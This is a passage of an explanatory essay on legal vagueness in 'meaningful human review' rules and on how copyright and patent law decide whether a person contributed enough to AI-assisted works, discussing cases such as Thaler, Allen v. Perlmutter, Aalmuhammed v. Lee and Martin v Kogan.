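A third category for borderline reviews, between token and meaningful ones, would need edges of its own. If it begins at 10 seconds, someone will ask why a nine-second review is clearly a token one, and a new sorites argument can start there. Similarly, twilight separates day from night, but nobody can say exactly when it begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

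Adding more categories does not help. As the philosopher Mark Sainsbury remarked, "You do not improve a bad idea by iterating it." A theory with infinitely many degrees of truth draws infinitely many sharp lines, including one between a review that scores 0.3 and one that scores slightly more.

Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion, partly because ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, replies that those who find the idea incoherent are confusing it with a different kind of doubly borderline case.

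Lawyers often propose a tie-break for doubtful cases. A data protection regulator, for example, might treat any review that is not clearly meaningful as no review. Criminal courts sometimes apply a similar rule of leniency and convict only in clear cases. Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, points out that a court must then judge what a clear case is, and "clear case" has borderline cases of its own. The tie-break would still help, because it would settle reviews that everyone agrees are doubtful. The regulator would then have difficulty only with reviews that are nearly clear, and there may be fewer of those.

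### "No sharp line, so no real distinction"

Some people take the sorites argument further and say that if no particular second separates a token review from a meaningful one, the difference between the two is not real, and a law that relies on it is a sham. The philosopher Peter Unger once argued this about vague words in general, holding that, strictly speaking, words such as "child" apply to nothing.

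The inference depends on the unstated premise that a real difference must have an exact boundary. Day and night are a counterexample, as are childhood and old age. Epistemicists would reject the inference for a different reason, because they think there is a sharp line. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, describes a parallel dispute in ethics. Some philosophers might reason that if there is no precise property of generosity, there is no such thing as generosity. Russ Shafer-Landau answers that generosity can be a real property even if there is no fact of the matter about whether some people have it.

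The inference is also of little use in a dispute, because both sides can use it. If a bank argues by small steps from its full reviews that its one-second clicks are also meaningful, it has no answer to an applicant who reverses the steps to argue that none of its reviews are. Unger's position avoids the contradiction by denying that any review is meaningful, however long it takes. Under the 2025 Act, every lending decision that began with a software recommendation would then be solely automated, and the bank would gain nothing by having someone read the file.

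The argument does support a weaker conclusion, that the choice of minimum is partly arbitrary if the sharp line is missing or nobody can find it. A lawmaker who sets the minimum at 47 seconds would then have no good reason to prefer 47 to 46, though the choice of 47 over one would not be arbitrary. Small steps can also be dangerous for practical reasons, since a bank that has got away with 40-second reviews may try 35 next. Asgeirsson notes that such slippery-slope arguments rest on evidence about what people are likely to do, not on the logic of the sorites.

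### How many seconds, and which things count

Vagueness differs from ambiguity, though the two are easy to confuse. A bank that promises "human review" could mean a check before the letter goes out or a second look after a complaint. The phrase is ambiguous, and the bank can clear it up by stating which one it meant. "Meaningful" is vague, so the bank cannot settle whether a 40-second review is meaningful by stating what it meant. If it announces that "meaningful" means "longer than 30 seconds", it has given the word a new sense.

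Generality is also different from vagueness. "A member of staff" covers both trainees and branch managers, but this breadth does not create doubtful cases. A term can be very general and still perfectly precise, as "prime number" is.

In everyday speech, "vague" often means "not specific enough". Soames once told a benefits officer that his two children were both over 21, and the officer replied that this was too vague, because the insurance covered some children up to 26. Hardly anyone could be a borderline case of being over 21, but the answer lacked a detail the officer needed. If a bank tells an applicant "an employee spent between one and 600 seconds on your file", the statement is also vague in the officer's sense, although it has almost no borderline cases.

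Philosophical vagueness takes two forms. The doubt can be about degree, as with the number of seconds, or about which features count. For example, no measurement would settle whether a surgeon who removes one head from a two-headed man has decapitated him, because nobody has had to decide whether "decapitate" means removing a head or leaving someone without one.

The English case *Garner v Burr* (1951) raised a question of the second kind. Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it along a road behind a tractor. The law made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted Burr, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed. The Lord Chief Justice accepted that a vehicle is primarily a means of carrying people or goods, and that the magistrates had not found that the coop contained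 anything. But he reasoned that the law was meant to protect road surfaces, and that iron wheels damage them whatever they carry.

"Meaningful" is vague in both ways. Even if people agreed on how many seconds a review should take, they could disagree about an employee who reads each file closely but can only halt a refusal, not grant the loan, or about one who has full authority but has never seen a payslip. A longer review would not resolve either disagreement. A court would have to ask, as in Burr's case, what the requirement is for, and the answer may be unclear if it has several purposes.

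Exact numbers do not always remove this second kind of doubt. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, quotes an Ontario regulation that banned taking bullfrogs unless the tibia, a leg bone, was at least five centimetres long. Endicott asks about a frog with one tibia above the limit and one below it, and about a curved tibia that measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. A 30-second minimum for loan files would raise similar questions, such as whether time the employee spends on the phone counts.

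### Core and penumbra

Lawyers usually describe this by saying that a legal term has a core of settled cases and a penumbra, or partial shadow, of disputed ones. H. L. A. Hart made the metaphor popular in the 1950s, although Bertrand Russell and the American judge Benjamin Cardozo had used it decades earlier. The 600-second review is in the core of "meaningful", the 40-second review is in the penumbra, and the one-second click is outside both. Hart thought that the law does not settle cases in the penumbra and that judges have discretion to decide them.

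Ronald Dworkin, Hart's most prominent critic, held that questions of legal rights virtually always have a right answer. Fairness is one reason to hope he was right. If the law did not settle whether 40 seconds was enough, a judge who rules against the bank imposes a liability the bank did not clearly have when it refused the loan.

Dworkin also denied that abstract legal standards are vague in the way that "heap" is. In his view, judges applying a ban on careless driving must work out what care drivers owe to other people, and their theory will supply whatever lines they need. They don't have to look for the exact point at which driving becomes careless. Someone could defend "meaningful human involvement" in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* objects to Dworkin's argument using the example of worn tyres. Driving on bald tyres is careless, and a tyre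 goes bald by losing rubber a molecule at a time. A theory of careless driving would be a bad one if a single molecule made the difference. By the same reasoning, a good theory of why the law requires human involvement in lending could explain why 600 seconds is enough and one is not, but it would not separate 46 seconds from 47.

Endicott concludes that vagueness leaves some cases legally indeterminate, and that higher-order vagueness defeats theories, including Dworkin's, which say that judges can always decide according to law. Courts must still decide these cases. For Endicott, judges have a duty to settle disputes that the law leaves open, separate from their duty to apply the law. They can compare the case with clear examples and ask whether it is similar enough, rather than look for a boundary. Judging what is "enough" requires weighing what is at stake. The employee's 40 seconds might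 be close enough to a proper review if the file was short and the employee checked the one figure that decided the outcome.

This freedom has a drawback, which Endicott illustrates with a row of defendants whom the state must prosecute "within a reasonable time". Their cases are identical except that each has waited one day longer than the last. A single day cannot make a wait unreasonable, but unless the court treats the whole row alike, it must at some point let one prosecution go ahead and dismiss the next. It will then have treated like cases differently, and nobody could have predicted where it would draw the line. Asgeirsson notes that the example assumes that one day never matters, which most theorists of vagueness reject. A milder form of the problem remains, because the court will still have to treat two adjacent defendants differently without being able to justify it by the one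 day between them.

When judges do fill a gap, the lawmaker's purpose can guide them. Soames imagines a father who, after a series of assaults by young men from out of town, warns his daughter Susan never to accept a ride from a stranger. Susan accepts a ride from an old lady she has often nodded to in the street. The lady is a borderline stranger, so it is unclear whether Susan obeyed, but Susan acted in line with her father's reason for the warning. If a town council passed the same rule and a court excused Susan, the court would be adding to the law, but it would also be deferring to the council because it based the addition on the council's purpose.

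### Whether vagueness does any good in law

Endicott argues that lawmakers sometimes have good reason to choose vague words. One of his examples is the British Children and Young Persons Act 1933, which makes it an offence to neglect a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering. The Act defines a child or young person exactly, as someone under 16, but leaves "neglect" vague. Parliament could have set how long parents may leave a child alone and how old a babysitter must be, but any figures would have caught some careful parents and missed some negligent ones. Endicott thinks precision can also be arbitrary when it separates a law from the reasons behind it.

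Jeremy Waldron, in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, defends words such as "reasonable" for a different reason. To apply such a word, people have to think about what they are doing, so using it may respect their intelligence more than setting a number would. A bank that has to provide "meaningful" involvement must consider what its reviewers are there to achieve. Waldron acknowledges that the people who follow the standard and the officials who enforce it may reach different answers. He also doubts that these words are vague in the philosophical sense, so his argument may not be a defence of vagueness.

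Roy Sorensen takes that doubt much further, arguing that vagueness has no function in law. He is an epistemicist, which means he thinks vague terms have sharp boundaries that we cannot locate. On this view, a judge who declares that the 40-second review was not meaningful asserts something the judge cannot know. *May Judges Sometimes Lie?* (2007) reports that Sorensen equates such rulings with lying and concludes that judges should avoid them as far as possible. He also thinks that people credit vagueness with the benefits of generality. "Meaningful involvement" is useful because it covers lending, recruitment and the suspension of drivers' accounts, and it would cover them just as well if it had no borderline cases.

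The charge of lying is the weaker of these arguments. On Soames's account, a court that rules on a borderline case is changing the law, even if it calls its work interpretation, and a decision to change the law is not a false report of what the law is. This reply assumes that the law had left the case open, which an epistemicist denies. In *Vagueness and the Law*, Soames therefore tests the rival theories by asking whether epistemicism can explain the usefulness of legal vagueness as well as the view that vague words are only partly defined does.

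The point about generality is harder to answer. Asgeirsson accepts that vagueness in law is sometimes valuable but warns against overestimating its value, and thinks that Endicott and Waldron attribute to it benefits that come from a related feature of language. Many legal terms combine several factors with no fixed way to weigh them against each other, as "meaningful" combines time, experience and authority. That flexibility lets a regulator accept a quick review by an expert and a slow one by a beginner. It would be just as useful even if the term were not vague and every combination of factors clearly passed or clearly failed.

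Vagueness can let lawmakers delay a decision. If they don't yet know how to treat 40-second reviews, they can leave them undecided until real cases show what goes wrong. Andrei Marmor, in *Varieties of Vagueness in the Law*, distinguishes vagueness that lawmakers cannot avoid from vagueness that they choose. Parliament could not have removed every borderline case from "meaningful human involvement", but it chose to leave more than it had to and gave the Secretary of State the power to settle some of them later.

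## How copyright decides whether a person has contributed enough

Courts were separating a person's contribution from a machine's long before generative AI existed. They apply copyright's originality threshold, the minimum creative choice of their own that a person must contribute for a work to be protected.

In the early 1880s a lithographic company sold copies of a portrait of Oscar Wilde by the photographer Napoleon Sarony. When Sarony sued, the company argued that the photograph had no author because a machine had produced it. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). It held that Sarony was the author because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

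The Court left open whether an ordinary photograph, with no such arrangement, would qualify. Later judges were more generous. In 1921, Judge Learned Hand held that pictures in a jewellery trade periodical were original enough.

*Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the statement that "No photograph, however simple, can be unaffected by the personal influence of the author."

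In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which hard work alone could earn copyright. Rural, a telephone company, had collected its customers' names, towns and numbers for a directory, and Feist copied listings from it into a larger one. The Court held that the listings were facts and that putting them in alphabetical order was not creative. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office's report on AI-generated works, quotes the Court's remark that the required level of creativity is "extremely low". Even a holiday snapshot that took a second can therefore have copyright.

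### Free and creative choices in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice adopted a similar test in *Infopaq* (2009), a case about a Danish media-monitoring company that stored eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles. The Court held that single words are not protected, but that even an eleven-word extract might be, because the choice, order and combination of words can be the author's own intellectual creation.

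*Painer* (2011) applied the test to a portrait photograph of a schoolgirl. The Court said a photographer can make free and creative choices about the background, pose and lighting beforehand, the framing and angle when taking the picture, and the developing technique or software afterwards. In *Brompton* (2020), a case about a folding bicycle, the Court held that copyright can protect a product's shape even if the product needs that shape to work, provided that the designer still had room for free and creative choices and used it.

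The Court tightened the wording in December 2025 in *Mio and konektra*, two joined disputes about furniture. It held that tables and shelving are subject to the same test as any other work. Technical constraints can rule out a free choice, and even a free choice must leave the imprint of the designer's personality on the object. The designer's intentions may help a court understand the object but are not decisive. Someone who made hundreds of free choices while working with a machine would therefore still have to show that those choices are visible in the result.

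### Kind before quantity

American and European courts look at what kind of contribution a person made before they consider how much the person contributed. Ideas, facts, hard work and money do not count, however much of them the person supplied. Expression, meaning the particular words, shapes or sounds that give an idea its form, counts even in small amounts. A person who writes a four-line poem usually has copyright in it, while someone who spends a year describing the plot of a novel to a friend has no copyright in the novel the friend writes.

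Xie and colleagues proposed a measure of human contribution to AI-assisted texts that, unlike copyright, credits the user with whatever information the prompt contains. A user who writes a long prompt full of ideas could score 80% on that measure and still have no copyright in the resulting text.

Copyright also covers only the elements that came from the author, so a person can contribute enough to qualify for copyright and still own very little of the work. In *Harney v. Sony*, a photographer had taken a picture of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church. The appeal court held that the photographer's copyright did not extend to the pose, the clothes or the church against a blue sky.

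This is why the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief defending one of its refusals, can describe authorship as "not a binary inquiry". Each element either came from the person or did not, but a work can contain elements of both kinds. Copyright can protect the chapters of a book that a person wrote without anyone having to decide what percentage of the whole book is human.

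### A work with no human contribution

In 2018, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026), Thaler said he had neither prompted the system nor edited the image. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in March 2025.

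The court based its decision on the wording of the Copyright Act. Bilzin Sumberg's *Authorship Requirement of AI Copyright* (2026) explains that an author must be able to own property, which a machine cannot do. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. These provisions make little sense if the author is software.

Thaler's side had a reasonable reply, set out in the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. American law has accepted corporations as authors for more than a century, even though they can't leave widows either. The UK has also protected computer-generated works since 1988, treating the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. But the D.C. Circuit required a human to create the work "in the first instance", and corporate authorship meets that requirement because an employee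 creates the work before the law treats the employer as its author.

On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. The ruling gives little guidance on how much human contribution is enough, because Thaler claimed none. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* notes that the ruling left open what happens when a person does contribute.

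### Why the Office says prompts are not enough

The Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report that prompts alone do not make the user the author of the output, given the technology then generally available. In its view, prompts convey ideas, and the system determines how the output expresses them.

The Office tested this by asking Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat with glasses, wearing a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified fog, soft light and "highly detailed wood". The picture showed the cat and the pipe but not the detailed wood. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the prompt again, it got a very different cat.

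People who commented on the Office's plans disagreed about users who keep revising a prompt until they like the result. One compared them to a painter who keeps adding paint until the canvas looks right. The Authors Guild compared them to someone spinning a roulette wheel. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, gave the example of a shopper who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. The shopper had the idea and chose the picture but did not paint it.

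A person can be the author of a work even when chance helps shape it. Jackson Pollock could not predict where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and the number of layers, and moved his body to apply them. The U.S. Copyright Office therefore says the issue is how much control the person had, not how predictable the outcome was. It accepts that an AI system might one day follow instructions so closely that its contribution would be mechanical.

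*Andrien*, a 1991 appeal decision, is a precedent for treating a person as the author of work that others carry out. A man assembled a set of maps and had a printing firm combine them. He could be the author because his directions were so specific that the printers had only to transcribe his expression.

### Protecting part of a work

The Office's registrations show how it separates the human elements from the rest.

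| Work | What the person did | The Office's decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Zarya of the Dawn* | Wrote a comic book's text and arranged AI images on its pages | Registered the text and the arrangement, but not the images |
| *Rose Enigma* | Drew a picture and had an AI system make it look realistic | Registered the parts of the drawing visible in the output |
| *Suryast* | Took a photograph and had software repaint it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* | Refused |
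| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* | Selected and arranged AI-generated parts within one image | Registered the selection and arrangement |

Kristina Kashtanova, who made the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, first registered all of it without mentioning that the images came from the image generator Midjourney. When the US Copyright Office found out, it issued a narrower registration in 2023. Kashtanova's "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts" did not make the images eligible for copyright, but the Office accepted that Kashtanova's own edits to individual images could qualify.

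Kashtanova's *Rose Enigma* began with the artist's own drawing, and Ankit Sahni's *Suryast* began with his own photograph. The Office could see Kashtanova's drawing in the finished picture, down to the placement of four leaves, but it could not separate Sahni's photograph from what the software had done. Sahni sued in California in May 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) describes *Suryast* as "grounded in Sahni's original photograph", so people can disagree about how much of the photograph survives. Software could apply Van Gogh's style a little more strongly at each step until the photograph disappeared, and no single step would obviously remove it. The test for what remains visible is therefore vague in the same way as the tests for human review.

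In *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, Ladhani (2026) proposes that the Office examine the nature of the human contribution, then its extent, and then whether it is perceptible in the work. This order fits the registrations well. Ladhani also suggests treating the number of attempts as part of the extent, which is harder to reconcile with *Feist*.

*A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which the Office registered in January 2025, is the hardest of these cases. Ladhani describes its creator, Kent Keirsey, as erasing and adjusting parts of the image by hand, and thinks that merely telling the software to make the changes would probably have failed. But Keirsey says he used about 35 rounds of inpainting, in which the user marks an area and the system generates new content for it. He chose which generated fragments to keep and where they went, and the registration covers only that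 selection and arrangement.

Copyright in the selection and arrangement of AI-generated text can give only limited protection. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* includes the decision on a book that Elisa Shupe made with ChatGPT. Shupe's lawyer argued that Shupe had adjusted almost every line, but the Copyright Office registered only the selection and arrangement of the text. Copying the whole book would infringe that copyright, but copying a few sentences probably would not.

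### Allen v. Perlmutter

The main American test case on prompting concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Its creator, Jason Allen, entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Each time, the system returned a grid of four images. Allen chose one, asked for variations on it and accepted one of those. He then fixed flaws in Photoshop and increased the resolution with other software.

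Allen applied to register the whole image in September 2022 without mentioning AI. The Office learned about Midjourney from press coverage and asked for the prompts. Allen said they covered the subject, tone, colours, composition and style, but he would not disclose the wording, comparing that to explaining a magic trick. The examiner found that Allen's edits had added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider a registration limited to them. Allen declined because he wanted protection for the entire image. After two unsuccessful requests for reconsideration, he sued in September 2024.

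Allen's main argument is that Midjourney is a tool like a camera. Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection?* reports his point that the camera captures the photograph, yet everyone accepts the photographer as its author. Allen also relies on the effort he put in and the quality of the work. According to Romano Law, he says he spent more than 100 hours on it. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that he argues in his motion that it would be impossible to call a prize-winning image "garden variety".

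The comparison with photography is partly persuasive. A tourist who points a phone at a fountain can get copyright after a single tap, while the Office would give Allen none for 624 prompts. But the tourist chose where to stand, what to include and when to tap. Those choices determine much of the picture, and the tourist's copyright doesn't extend to the fountain itself.

In its January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office agrees that an author may use a machine, but says that Allen exercised no control comparable to posing a sitter or arranging the light. One prompt in its evidence, "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. Another, for a happy white bunny with low ears, produced several bunnies with high ears. Midjourney warned in its documentation that a user who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a cake.

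The Office objects that Midjourney, not Allen, determined most of what the image shows. It says the prize does not change this, because the Office never found the image insufficiently creative. Two pictures that look identical could therefore have different legal status if a person painted one and a machine generated the other.

Allen also argues that artists can adopt lucky accidents. In a 1951 case about engravings, *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, the court suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the result and copyright it. The Office replies that the engraver adopts a mark made by their own hand, whereas Allen wants to adopt a whole image that someone or something else made. Allen conceded that choosing a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner, but he does not accept that prompting is comparable.

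Allen filed a reply in February 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending on 28 May, and no ruling from the Colorado court has come to light since. A decision may settle less than people hope, because the court is reviewing whether the refusal was lawful on the evidence the Office had. The Office argues that even a win for Allen would only send the application back for another look. The Office said it refused the application because Allen would not exclude the AI-generated material from his claim, although it made up more than a trivial part of the image. The court could therefore rule mainly on the requirement to exclude such material and say little about prompts.

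### Whether prompt 601 could matter if prompt 600 did not

Under copyright law, authorship does not depend on the number of prompts a person writes. So if 600 prompts do not make someone an author, it is not absurd to conclude that one more would not either, and that even a million would not. Unlike the similar sorites argument about the length of a review, this reasoning does not lead to an absurd conclusion.

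Suppose one Midjourney image in a thousand would have satisfied Allen, and each prompt produced four images at random. After 600 prompts, he would have had about a 91% chance (1 − 0.999^2400) of seeing at least one satisfactory image. Prompt 601 would have a 0.4% chance of producing one, the same as prompt 1. More attempts would make Allen more likely to find a suitable image without giving him any more control over what was in it.

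This model is unfair to Allen in one respect, because he kept revising his prompts. Better wording might have raised the proportion of satisfactory images from one in a thousand to one in fifty. The Office says there is no sign that the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th, which may be true of the software but overlooks what Allen learned. But what he learned could affect the final image only through the final prompt. Someone who typed that prompt on the first attempt would have had the same control over the image as Allen.

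Japan's 2024 guidelines sensibly list the number of attempts at generating a work as a factor but give a high number no weight in itself. Repeated attempts can support a copyright claim when the user checks each output and revises the instructions in response.

A 601st prompt could matter if it did something different from the first 600. If a user told the system to keep the picture but move the window to the left and make the sitter look down, and the system did exactly that, the user would have determined two visible elements. Midjourney now lets users select and regenerate a region of an image, and the Office's 2025 report accepts that such tools can give users control over individual elements. The brief in Allen's case excludes newer models, released from early 2025, that can edit images on instruction. The Office's conclusion about prompts therefore depends partly on technology that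 has already changed.

The ability to change an owl jug's handle and leave the rest alone is a better test of the user's control than the ability to get the same image every time. Midjourney users can set a seed, a number that fixes the random starting point, so that the same prompt produces nearly the same picture. The jugs would stop varying, but the user still would not have chosen the shape of the handle.

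None of this gives copyright a sharp line. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the Office asks whether a human author has "determined sufficient expressive elements", and "sufficient" is as vague as "meaningful". The courts have avoided arguing about the number of prompts only by asking about control instead, which is where the doubtful cases now arise.

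### Proof of creative choices in China

Chinese courts have been more willing to credit prompts. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), Li had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and Liu had used it without permission to illustrate a poem. Li had chosen more than 150 prompts, then adjusted the settings and added further prompts. The Beijing Internet Court held that these choices reflected Li's own aesthetic judgement, treated Li as the author and protected the picture.

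The number of Li's prompts is not comparable with Allen's 624, because most of Li's were short phrases entered together, many of them naming things to keep out of the picture. Li then changed a few settings one at a time and could show how the picture changed. That is better evidence of control than a long series of fresh attempts, although the system still chose most of the woman's features. The Copyright Office would probably have refused to register the picture.

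Chinese courts have asked for more proof in later cases. In a case that became public in 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs that a designer had made with Midjourney. The designer could not reproduce the pictures or provide original records that showed enough creative choice. The same year, in a dispute over a picture of a cat pendant, the Beijing Internet Court held that people who claim copyright in AI-generated pictures must explain and prove how they made them, and that reconstructing the process afterwards was not enough.

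These rulings do not necessarily raise the originality threshold. A user who kept the prompts, settings and intermediate images could still win on the reasoning in *Li v. Liu*, but a user who made the same choices without keeping any record of them would lose. Allen, who would not show the Copyright Office his prompts, might also have struggled to prove his contribution to the Beijing court.

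## Joint authors and joint inventors

When several people make something together, courts may have to decide who counts as an author or inventor, and then what each of them gets. They have done both for people whose contributions were very unequal.

### Control in *Aalmuhammed v. Lee*

In 1991 Spike Lee was making *Malcolm X* for Warner Brothers. Its star, Denzel Washington, asked Jefri Aalmuhammed, who had made a documentary about Malcolm X, to help him prepare. Aalmuhammed later produced evidence that he had done much more. He said he had rewritten dialogue, created at least two scenes, directed actors on set, chosen the prayers and edited parts of the film. The credits listed him, far down the list, as an "Islamic Technical Consultant". He sued, claiming to be a co-author of the whole film.

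Under the US Copyright Act, a joint work needs two or more authors who intend to merge their contributions into a single whole. In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that Aalmuhammed might have written copyrightable material and that everyone meant it to form part of one film. He still lost, because the court held that he was not one of the film's "authors". Copyright's originality test requires very little creativity, and the court thought it useless for identifying a film's authors because the hairstylist would pass it too.

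For cases where the contributors have no contract on the point, the court gave three main criteria:

- whether the person exercised control over the work
- whether the contributors showed outwardly that they meant to be co-authors, as Gilbert and Sullivan did by putting both names on *The Pirates of Penzance*
- whether the work's appeal depends on both contributions, in shares that nobody can appraise

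The court expected control to be the most important factor in many cases. Aalmuhammed had none, because Lee was free to ignore everything he suggested.

The court took its idea of the author as a "master mind" from the Supreme Court's decision on Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde. That decision is weak support, because nobody in the case claimed to have made the photograph jointly with Sarony. The court's better argument is a practical one. If directors could lose sole ownership by accepting good advice, they would stop asking for it, and research assistants, editors and former lovers could all lay claim to a writer's work. The court was still using the same criteria in 2022, when it held in *Stillwater Ltd v. Antonia Basilotta* that a company had not proved that some recordings were a joint work.

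A contributor who passes the test gains a lot, because American courts ordinarily treat joint authors as equal owners, however unequal their contributions, unless they have agreed otherwise. If Aalmuhammed had supplied 5% of the film and counted as one of two authors, he would have owned half of it. A court that has to choose between awarding half and awarding nothing has good reason to make the test hard to pass. Hughes (2014), a professor who filed a brief in a later case before the same court, argued that the control test misreads the Act and that joint authorship does not require equal ownership.

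The court did let Aalmuhammed pursue a claim for the reasonable value of his services. (Lee had already paid him $25,000, and he had not cashed a $100,000 cheque from Washington.) Someone who doesn't qualify as an author may therefore still get money roughly in proportion to their work, but no ownership of the film.

### A 20% share in *Martin v Kogan*

Nicholas Martin, a television writer, wrote the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins* (2016), a film about a rich New Yorker who sang opera very badly. Julia Kogan, an opera singer, was his partner during the early drafts. She said they had developed the story together, but Martin said he had written every word and she had supplied musical facts, criticism and encouragement. In 2017 a judge declared Martin the sole author.

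In *Martin v Kogan* (2019), the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial and restated the English test for joint authorship. Joint authors must work together to a common design, and their contributions must not be distinct. Each must also contribute something that expresses their own intellectual creation, the standard the EU's Court of Justice used for originality in *Infopaq*. In a screenplay, the plot and characters count as well as the words, so asking who did the writing is never enough. English law sets the minimum contribution for a joint author at about the level copyright requires for any work, a standard the Ninth Circuit had refused to adopt.

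The need for a common design excludes many helpers. Ezra Pound cut and revised *The Waste Land* heavily, but the Court of Appeal explained that he was not a joint author because he acted as T. S. Eliot's friend and critic. A session musician who added a four-bar riff to a pop song became a joint author, although others had largely conceived the song before hiring him. The musician probably contributed less than Pound, but he was working on a joint project.

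At the retrial in 2021, Mr Justice Meade found that Kogan was a joint author and gave her 20% of the copyright. English law also starts from a presumption of equal shares, as DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, explains, but a court can depart from it when the circumstances justify doing so. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Martin v Kogan 2*, Meade divided the work into two stages. He treated the planning, up to the final story outline, as a third of the whole and credited Kogan with a third of it. He treated the writing of the screenplay as the other two thirds and credited her with a tenth. Those fractions give

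(1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 1/10) ≈ 0.18

or about 18%, slightly below the 20% she received. Meade called the assessment "highly subjective" and took a broad-brush approach. This sounds like a weakness, but a mistake of two percentage points in Kogan's share moves only 2% of the ownership. A mistake about whether someone had enough control to be one of two equal authors moves half of it.

The two courts also treated the final say differently. Lee's power to accept or reject Aalmuhammed's suggestions was a main reason why Aalmuhammed was not an author. Martin had the same power over Kogan's suggestions, but the Court of Appeal held that this did not rule out joint authorship, though it could be evidence of whether the two had collaborated and could affect their shares. Meade gave it little weight when he set the shares, because the only creative decision was whether to include what the other person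 had proposed. A bank employee who can only accept or reject a system's recommendations has this kind of final say. It is strong evidence of who is in charge on the American approach, but adds little to a person's contribution on Meade's.

Kogan owned only 20% of the copyright, but this gave her a full veto over what Martin did with the screenplay. Simkins' *Florence Foster Jenkins case* (2021) reports that he had infringed her copyright from the date she withdrew her consent to his dealings with the screenplay. The film companies, however, had a defence as long as they paid for her share in future.

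Those companies warned that investors would be afraid of researchers and "sounding boards" later claiming authorship. Meade replied that Kogan had done far more than research or act as a sounding board, and that investors could protect themselves with contracts and proper enquiries. Martin had already taken such a precaution. He worried that a director and the director's wife, who had discussed the project with him, would claim a share of the authorship, so he offered them part of his writing income. They later agreed on 15%.

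### Conception and the Pannu factors

Under American patent law, an inventor is someone who conceived the invention, which means forming in their mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A research plan or a general goal does not qualify. The idea must be clear enough for a person of ordinary skill to put it into practice without extensive research.

Few inventions come from one person, so the courts need a test for partial contributions. They use the Pannu factors, which take their name from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 decision of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases. A joint inventor must:

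- contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or to putting it into practice
- make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the full invention
- do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors

Control is not among the factors. A junior chemist with no authority over a project could qualify as a joint inventor with one good idea, while the laboratory head who approved the budget would not. Because a contribution is measured against the full invention, the same idea might be enough for a simple hinge but too little for an aircraft. How much counts as "not insignificant" remains vague.

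Under American patent law, joint inventors who pass this test are presumed to own equal shares of the entire patent unless they agree otherwise, even if one of them contributed to only one of its claims (the numbered statements that define what the patent covers). A fairly small contributor can therefore pass the threshold and receive an equal share. Courts may be tempted to set a high threshold when shares are equal, but they do not have to. The problem is less pressing for patents because most employees sign their rights over to their employer.

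### The patent guidance of 2024 and 2025

The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (February 2024) explained how examiners should apply these tests to people who had used AI. It repeated that only a human can be an inventor, as the Federal Circuit had held in a separate case brought by Stephen Thaler. It also acknowledged that an AI system may do things that would count as inventorship if a human did them. The Office therefore applied the Pannu factors to a person working with AI, much as if the system were a human collaborator who could not be named as an inventor.

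At least one person had to have contributed significantly to each claim, and examiners were to reject any claim that failed this test. The USPTO admitted that there was no bright-line rule for what was significant, according to Fish & Richardson's *USPTO Says AI-Assisted Inventions Not Categorically Unpatentable in New Guidance*. Someone who only presented a problem to an AI system might not qualify, but the way a person built a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be significant enough.

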